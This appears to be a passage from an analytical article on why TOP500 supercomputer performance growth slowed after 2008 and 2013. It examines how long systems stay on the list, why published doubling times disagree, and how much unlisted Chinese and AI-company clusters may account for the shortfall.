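Electricity is more important as a physical limit than as an expense. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running Frontier at 22.7 MW all year would cost about $20 million. Lockwood (2025), in *SC'25 recap*, puts the cost of financing a leading US supercomputer at roughly $100 million a year and writes that centers have received a new machine about every five years. These figures suggest that each machine costs about $500 million and that electricity adds a fifth to that. Benhari and colleagues state that by 2008 running a supercomputer cost more than buying and maintaining it, but this seems implausible for the largest systems.

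A center that can easily pay for electricity may still reach the limit of its building's power supply. Feldman points out that it must then build a larger facility, wait for more efficient hardware or send some of its work to the cloud. Each of these choices slows the growth of the list.

Lockwood's round number isn't enough to tell whether laboratories paid more for each generation of machines. Comparing the prices of the No. 1 systems from ASCI Red to El Capitan would help only if the figures were adjusted first, because announced contract values may include development, storage or years of maintenance. The comparison would also reveal little about the systems ranked No. 500, where the slowdown began.

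### Longer on the list

Machines also began to stay on the list longer. The published figures seem to contradict each other, mostly because they measure different things:

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Strohmaier and colleagues, 2015 | 1.26 years | "Average age" since installation, up to 2012 |
| The Next Platform, on Strohmaier's 2019 talk | 7.6 months, later more than 15 | Average age of the systems on a list |
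| Feldman, 2017 | Tripled since 2008; twice the historical average | Time an average system spends on the list |
| Benhari and colleagues, 2024 | 1.4 years | Number of appearances times six months, for all systems since 1993 |
| Benhari and colleagues, 2025 | About 5 years | 500 places divided by about 100 new systems a year since 2020 |

The 7.6 months and the 1.26 years (15 months) probably describe the same lists, the first as the average age of the systems and the second, despite its label, as their average full stay. When 190 systems are new on each list, or 380 a year, the average stay is 500 / 380 years, about 16 months. If all systems stay equally long, those on the list at any moment are on average halfway through their stay, so their average age is about 8 months.

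The later figures also fit. About 100 systems dropped off at each of the four lists of 2014 and 2015, which implies an average stay of two and a half years and an average age of 15 months. Feldman's tripling starts from 2008, when record turnover had cut the average stay to about 10 months. The Next Platform applies the 7.6 months to the list's "first 23 years", which can't be right if the average age had doubled by 2013. The first 15 years would make sense. Benhari and colleagues' figure of 1.4 years is low because most of the systems ever listed date from the years of fast turnover.

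Feldman considered it almost certain that users were keeping their machines longer. The list data don't establish this, because slower growth by itself keeps a machine on the list longer. A machine that enters at twice the speed of No. 500 drops off when the entry level has doubled. That takes 13 months at a growth factor of 1.91 a year, 19 months at 1.55 and 31 months at 1.31, even if its owner keeps it running equally long in each case. Benhari and colleagues put the working life of a supercomputer at five to seven years, much longer than most stay on the list. Retirement dates would show whether working lives have lengthened.

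A system's working life has recently begun to limit how long it stays on the list. The Next Platform counted 45 new systems in November 2025, and TOP500 (2026) reports 27 in November 2026, the fewest ever. At 27 per list, replacing all 500 would take more than nine years. Owners will retire many machines before then, and Lockwood notes that retired systems already leave the list long before faster ones would push them off.

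In 2019 Strohmaier said there was "no escaping Dennard Scaling anymore". He was more cautious about the cause when he presented the November 2025 list. By then China had stopped submitting new machines, and the big AI companies' systems were largely missing from the list. According to Lockwood, Strohmaier said that growth had "tremendously slowed down" and that "we don't have proof of what is actually the reason for that".

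## Growth since 2013, and the machines the list does not contain

None of the three series has returned to its old growth rate since 2013. LineShine led the November 2026 list with 2.198 Eflop/s, according to TOP500 (2026). The Russian trade site ServerNews (2026), in *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю*, gives 2.857 Pflop/s for No. 500 and 19.57 Eflop/s for the total. Compared with the list of 13 years earlier:

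| Series | November 2013 | November 2026 | Multiple | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | 33.9 Pflop/s | 2.198 Eflop/s | 65 | 1.38 | 26 months |
| No. 500 | 117.8 Tflop/s | 2.857 Pflop/s | 24 | 1.28 | 34 months |
| Total | 250 Pflop/s | 19.57 Eflop/s | 78 | 1.40 | 25 months |

In 2015 the editors expected performance to grow by a factor of 1.55 a year, or roughly 100-fold in 11 years. At the rates in the table, 11 years of growth comes to 34-fold for No. 1, 15-fold for No. 500 and 40-fold for the total.

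For No. 500, though, the forecast held for longer than these averages suggest. The editors' trend started in 2008, and over the next ten years the entry level rose from 9.0 Tflop/s to about 0.71 Pflop/s. That is a factor of 79, and growth of 1.55 a year would give 80. No. 500 had made up for its weak years around 2014 and was back on the editors' line by mid-2018. Then it fell away, as the figures for June 2024 in *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* help to show:

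| List | No. 500 | Growth per year since previous row | Total | Growth per year since previous row | Average system / No. 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 0.118 Pflop/s | | 0.25 Eflop/s | | 4.2 |
| June 2018 | 0.71 Pflop/s | 1.48 | 1.21 Eflop/s | 1.41 | 3.4 |
| June 2024 | 2.13 Pflop/s | 1.20 | 8.21 Eflop/s | 1.38 | 7.7 |
| November 2026 | 2.857 Pflop/s | 1.13 | 19.57 Eflop/s | 1.43 | 13.7 |

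This slowdown at the bottom of the list is bigger than the one in 2008. June 2018 is a convenient starting point, but the slowdown may have begun a year or so later. The list's total performance, however, has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year throughout, so the list has become far more top-heavy than it was in 1993 or 2013.

### Uneven growth at the top

Benhari and colleagues measured growth in four-year steps, from November to November. Multiplying their ratios gives 1.10 Eflop/s for No. 1 and 4.87 Eflop/s for the whole list in November 2022. The last row of the table below continues their series from that date.

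| Period | No. 1, multiple | Per year | Total, multiple | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | 13.2 | 1.91 | 7.1 | 1.63 |
| 2014–2018 | 4.2 | 1.43 | 4.6 | 1.46 |
| 2018–2022 | 7.7 | 1.66 | 3.4 | 1.36 |
| 2022–2026 | 2.0 | 1.19 | 4.0 | 1.42 |

The rebound in the No. 1 system's growth after 2018 depends on Frontier, which became the first listed exascale machine in 2022. If Frontier had come a year later, Japan's Fugaku would still have led in 2022 with 442 Pflop/s, and the top system's performance would have grown by a factor of 3.1 from 2018 to 2022. Since Frontier, El Capitan and LineShine have together only doubled the record.

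Benhari and colleagues credit accelerators with the faster growth at the top of the list. The number of systems with accelerators rose from 90 in June 2015 to 291 in November 2026, and four of the five exascale machines use them (LineShine is the exception). But the list's total performance grew more slowly in 2018–2022 than in the four years before, so accelerators didn't restore the old trend for the list as a whole.

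The November 2026 list had the same top ten as the June list and only 27 new systems. The fastest newcomer, South Korea's HANGANG, entered at No. 12 with 342.6 Pflop/s. Since June, the list's total performance had risen 4.4 percent and the entry level 7.3 percent. ServerNews, in an article whose title means "the most boring TOP500 in history", concluded that the market had matured.

One static top ten is weak evidence for that. In the six months before, the list's total performance had risen by 25 percent, from 14.99 to 18.74 Eflop/s, and LineShine alone accounted for more than half of the increase. The low turnover is stronger evidence because it reflects hundreds of separate decisions to buy a machine and submit a result. Before 2012, a typical list had about 190 new systems.

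### Why published doubling times disagree

Over the whole record, from June 1993 to November 2026, the performance of No. 1 grew by a factor of 1.68 a year, that of No. 500 by 1.60 and the total by 1.64. The doubling times are 16, 18 and 17 months. Benhari and colleagues report a longer average doubling time for Rmax of 1.87 years, or 22 months.

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) convert Benhari and colleagues' doubling time of 1.87 years to a growth factor of 1.45 a year and attribute it to the largest TOP500 machine from 1994 to 2023. But Benhari and colleagues plot both the No. 1 system and the average of all 500, and they don't state which of the two the doubling time describes or how they calculated it.

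An annual growth factor of 1.45 can't be right for No. 1 over the whole period. At that rate, the leader's performance would have risen from 59.7 Gflop/s in June 1993 to 4.7 Pflop/s in November 2023, but Frontier reached 1,194 Pflop/s, about 250 times as much. The actual factor between those dates was 1.74 a year. A factor of 1.45 is also too low for the average, since the total grew by a factor of 1.66 a year from June 1993 to June 2024.

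A doubling time of 1.87 years is close to the rate in the later part of the record. From November 2013 to November 2023, the speed of the No. 1 machine doubled every 1.95 years. A fit that includes all the earlier lists can still produce such a result, depending on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, a 10 percent error counts the same in 1995 as in 2023. If the fit minimizes squared errors in the speeds themselves, the latest machines largely determine the result because they are millions of times as fast as the earliest.

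Suppose performance grows by a factor of 1.85 a year for 20 years and then by 1.40 a year for ten. The average growth calculated from the endpoints is a factor of 1.69 a year, a doubling every 16 months. In a fit to the raw speeds, the last two yearly points account for about three quarters of the sum of squares, so the fitted growth is close to 1.40 a year, a doubling every 25 months. It is only a guess that Benhari and colleagues fitted the raw speeds, but they published their code, so someone could check.

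The measured growth rate of the No. 1 system depends just as much on the choice of dates. In the table of four-year periods, its doubling time ranges from 13 months (2010–2014) to 48 months (2022–2026). The doubling time of the list's total performance stays between 17 and 27 months, so the total is a better basis for general statements about the list.

### Missing Chinese machines

Submission to the TOP500 is voluntary. According to Benhari and colleagues, owners measure their own systems with almost no independent checks, and many stay off the list for geopolitical or economic reasons. China, the clearest case, had 206 systems on the list in June 2018. In November 2026 it had 18 and ranked seventh, while the United States led with 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

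LineShine's debut in June 2026 ended what James (2026), in *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, called years of Chinese absence. China still had systems on the list during those years but kept its biggest new ones off it. One of them is Sunway OceanLight, which Pilz and colleagues include in their own data as the first system with more than 100,000 chips usable for AI. TOP500 notes that no one reported another big Chinese system in November, though a smaller China Telecom cloud system with Chinese processors and accelerators did appear.

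Chinese supercomputers missing from the list could change which machine ranked first in a given year, but they hardly affect the long-run growth of the total. Adding three machines the size of LineShine would raise the November 2026 total to 26.2 Eflop/s and the annual growth factor since 2013 from 1.40 to 1.43.

The effect could be larger at the bottom of the list, because China held 206 of the 500 places in 2018. In June 2026, according to TOP500's highlights, the system at rank 313 ran at 4.66 Pflop/s. If China had submitted another 187 machines faster than that, this system would have been No. 500, and the entry level would have grown by a factor of 1.26 a year since June 2018 instead of 1.18, which is noticeably faster but still far below 1.55.

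### Missing company machines

Cloud and AI companies leave a bigger gap in the list. Benhari and colleagues write that the list has become less complete over the past ten years because it lacks most machines of the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centers. Among the companies that do take part, Microsoft ranks seventh with Eagle, and the Italian oil company Eni has two systems in the top ten.

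In *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*, Stokel-Walker (2026) calls running HPL a "distraction" for a company with a large AI cluster. A good HPL result can take days of tuning. Pilz and colleagues value the hardware of Colossus, a cluster of the AI company xAI, at $7 billion, which is almost $5 million a day over an assumed four years of use.

Pilz and colleagues tried to fill the gap from public sources. They collected about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, using company announcements, TOP500 entries with many GPUs and records of notable AI models. To qualify, a system needed AI chips on a single campus and at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading AI system of its day. They then fitted growth rates to the 57 systems that had ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up:

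| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Performance (theoretical peak, 16-bit) | 2.5 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 |
| Performance per chip | 1.6 |
| Hardware cost, adjusted for inflation | 1.9 |
| Power | 2.0 |

This split between the number of chips and performance per chip resembles the editors' socket analysis, but AI companies increased the number of chips by 60 percent a year, about twice the rate at which TOP500 buyers added sockets before 2008.

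The leading AI systems grew faster than the TOP500's total because spending on them rose. Their performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and their cost by a factor of 1.9, so performance per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.3. At constant spending, they would have grown no faster than the TOP500's total. Pilz and colleagues also found that the performance of leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year and that of leading public systems by a factor of 1.9. Companies' share of AI computing rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025.

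Pilz and colleagues estimate that the data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Government systems are probably overrepresented because governments publish more. The growth rate also depends on the method, as it does for the TOP500. Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had a little over 50 times the 16-bit performance of Summit, the leader in January 2019, which means growth by a factor of only about 1.9 a year. The fit to the top ten gives a higher factor, 2.5, because Summit was far faster than most other systems of its time. On the TOP500, performance grew by a factor of 1.5 a year from Summit in November 2018 to El Capitan in November 2024, so AI systems still grew faster when only the leaders are compared.

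#### 16-bit peak and 64-bit Rmax

Colossus's 16-bit figure is not directly comparable with LineShine's Rmax, which measures 64-bit performance. A 16-bit number takes a quarter of the memory of a 64-bit one, and a chip can fit many more 16-bit multipliers into the same area. How much faster this makes a machine depends on its design.

The HPL-MxP benchmark gives an idea of how much speed different machines gain from low-precision arithmetic. It lets a computer do most of the calculation in low precision and then refine the answer to 64-bit accuracy, a method the TOP500's rules forbid. El Capitan runs 9.6 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on HPL, LineShine 3.6 times, and CHIE-4, a SoftBank system with Nvidia's B200 chips, 24.4 times. CHIE-4 has less than a third of Fugaku's speed on HPL, but on HPL-MxP it reaches 3.3 Eflop/s, compared with 2.0 for Fugaku.

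The gap also affects growth rates, because 16-bit performance grows faster than 64-bit performance in the same machines when chipmakers devote more of each new chip to short formats. Part of the 2.5 therefore reflects this change in chip design. The figure is also based on theoretical peak performance, and machines achieve different shares of their peak. On HPL, LineShine reaches 80 percent of its peak, while Aurora, the US system at No. 4, reaches 51 percent.

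### How much the missing machines explain

Colossus's performance can be estimated roughly from Eagle, which uses the same H100 chips as much of Colossus and has an HPL result. Eagle's listed core count corresponds to 14,400 H100s, so its Rmax is about 39 Tflop/s per chip. At that rate, the 200,000 chips of Colossus would reach 7.8 Eflop/s, or 40 percent of the combined Rmax of the November 2026 list. A cluster that large would probably do worse per chip, but even at half the rate it would outperform LineShine.

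Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, estimates that the world's AI chips are equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*. The same conversion gives an upper limit of about 585 Eflop/s for these chips, 30 times the list's total. If the list's total had kept growing after November 2013 by a factor of 1.80 a year, its rate from June 2008 to June 2013, it would now be about 520 Eflop/s.

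The two numbers are close, but a complete list would not necessarily be back on the old trend. The 15 million figure measures AI performance, and many newer chips are much weaker at 64-bit arithmetic than their AI performance suggests. The chips are also spread across far more than 500 machines. Still, the missing capacity is of the same order as the shortfall, and no one can claim that much for the missing Chinese laboratories.

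The entry level depends even more on who submits. KAIROS, a French system ranked No. 446 in June 2026, reached 3.05 Pflop/s while drawing 46 kilowatts. Judging by its core count, it probably uses 64 Nvidia superchips. About 60 such chips were enough for a place on the November list. Since such a small machine qualifies, neither power nor chip technology can be limiting the performance of No. 500.

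If No. 500 had kept to the editors' trend line after June 2018, growing by a factor of 1.55 a year, it would have reached 23.7 Pflop/s by June 2026, roughly the speed of the system at rank 90. For No. 500 to be that fast, the list would need about 410 more machines of at least that speed. Each would need about 600 H100s at Eagle's performance per chip. Millions of AI chips are in use, so that many unlisted machines very probably exist. Much of the slowdown at No. 500 since 2018 may therefore come from owners not submitting their machines.

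Unlisted AI supercomputers can't explain the earlier slowdown. In 2019, the largest AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues found were still government machines such as Summit, which the TOP500 listed. The breaks in the growth trend in 2008 and 2013 came well before companies built AI clusters on today's scale. Cloud companies had large data centers by then, but nobody has shown that enough of their machines would have qualified for the list to keep the old trend going.

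#### Spending that moved

A machine can also be missing from the list because nobody built it. The list's organizers made a similar point in November 2026, which 翁 quotes from the trade publication Network World. They said growth had moved to AI factories, and from capability systems, built to run one huge problem, to capacity systems, which run many smaller jobs. Shilov (2026) likewise wrote in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that AI data centers "soak up" new hardware. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Ефект плато в ексафлопсну еру* (2026), a Ukrainian analysis, also links the plateau to investment in AI factories.

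AI companies may have added their spending to what laboratories and other firms would have spent anyway. In that case, the list misses some growth, but the systems on it are no fewer or slower than they would otherwise have been. Alternatively, AI companies may have outbid the usual buyers for chips, delaying some supercomputers or preventing them from being built, which would slow scientific computing.

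The list only partly supports the idea of outbidding. The fall to 27 new systems fits it, since demand for AI chips was at a record. But the entry level was already growing by a factor of only 1.20 a year between 2018 and 2024, mostly before the AI boom. A shortage of AI chips should also hit systems with accelerators hardest, yet the number of these systems on the list rose from 255 to 291 in the year to November 2026. By The Next Platform's count, 21 new machines with Nvidia's H100, H200 or B200 chips made up 47 percent of the peak performance that new systems added in November 2025. Buyers who submit to the TOP500 were still getting the chips, though perhaps fewer than they wanted. Measuring any shortfall would require data on orders and delivery times, which neither the TOP500 nor Pilz and colleagues collect.
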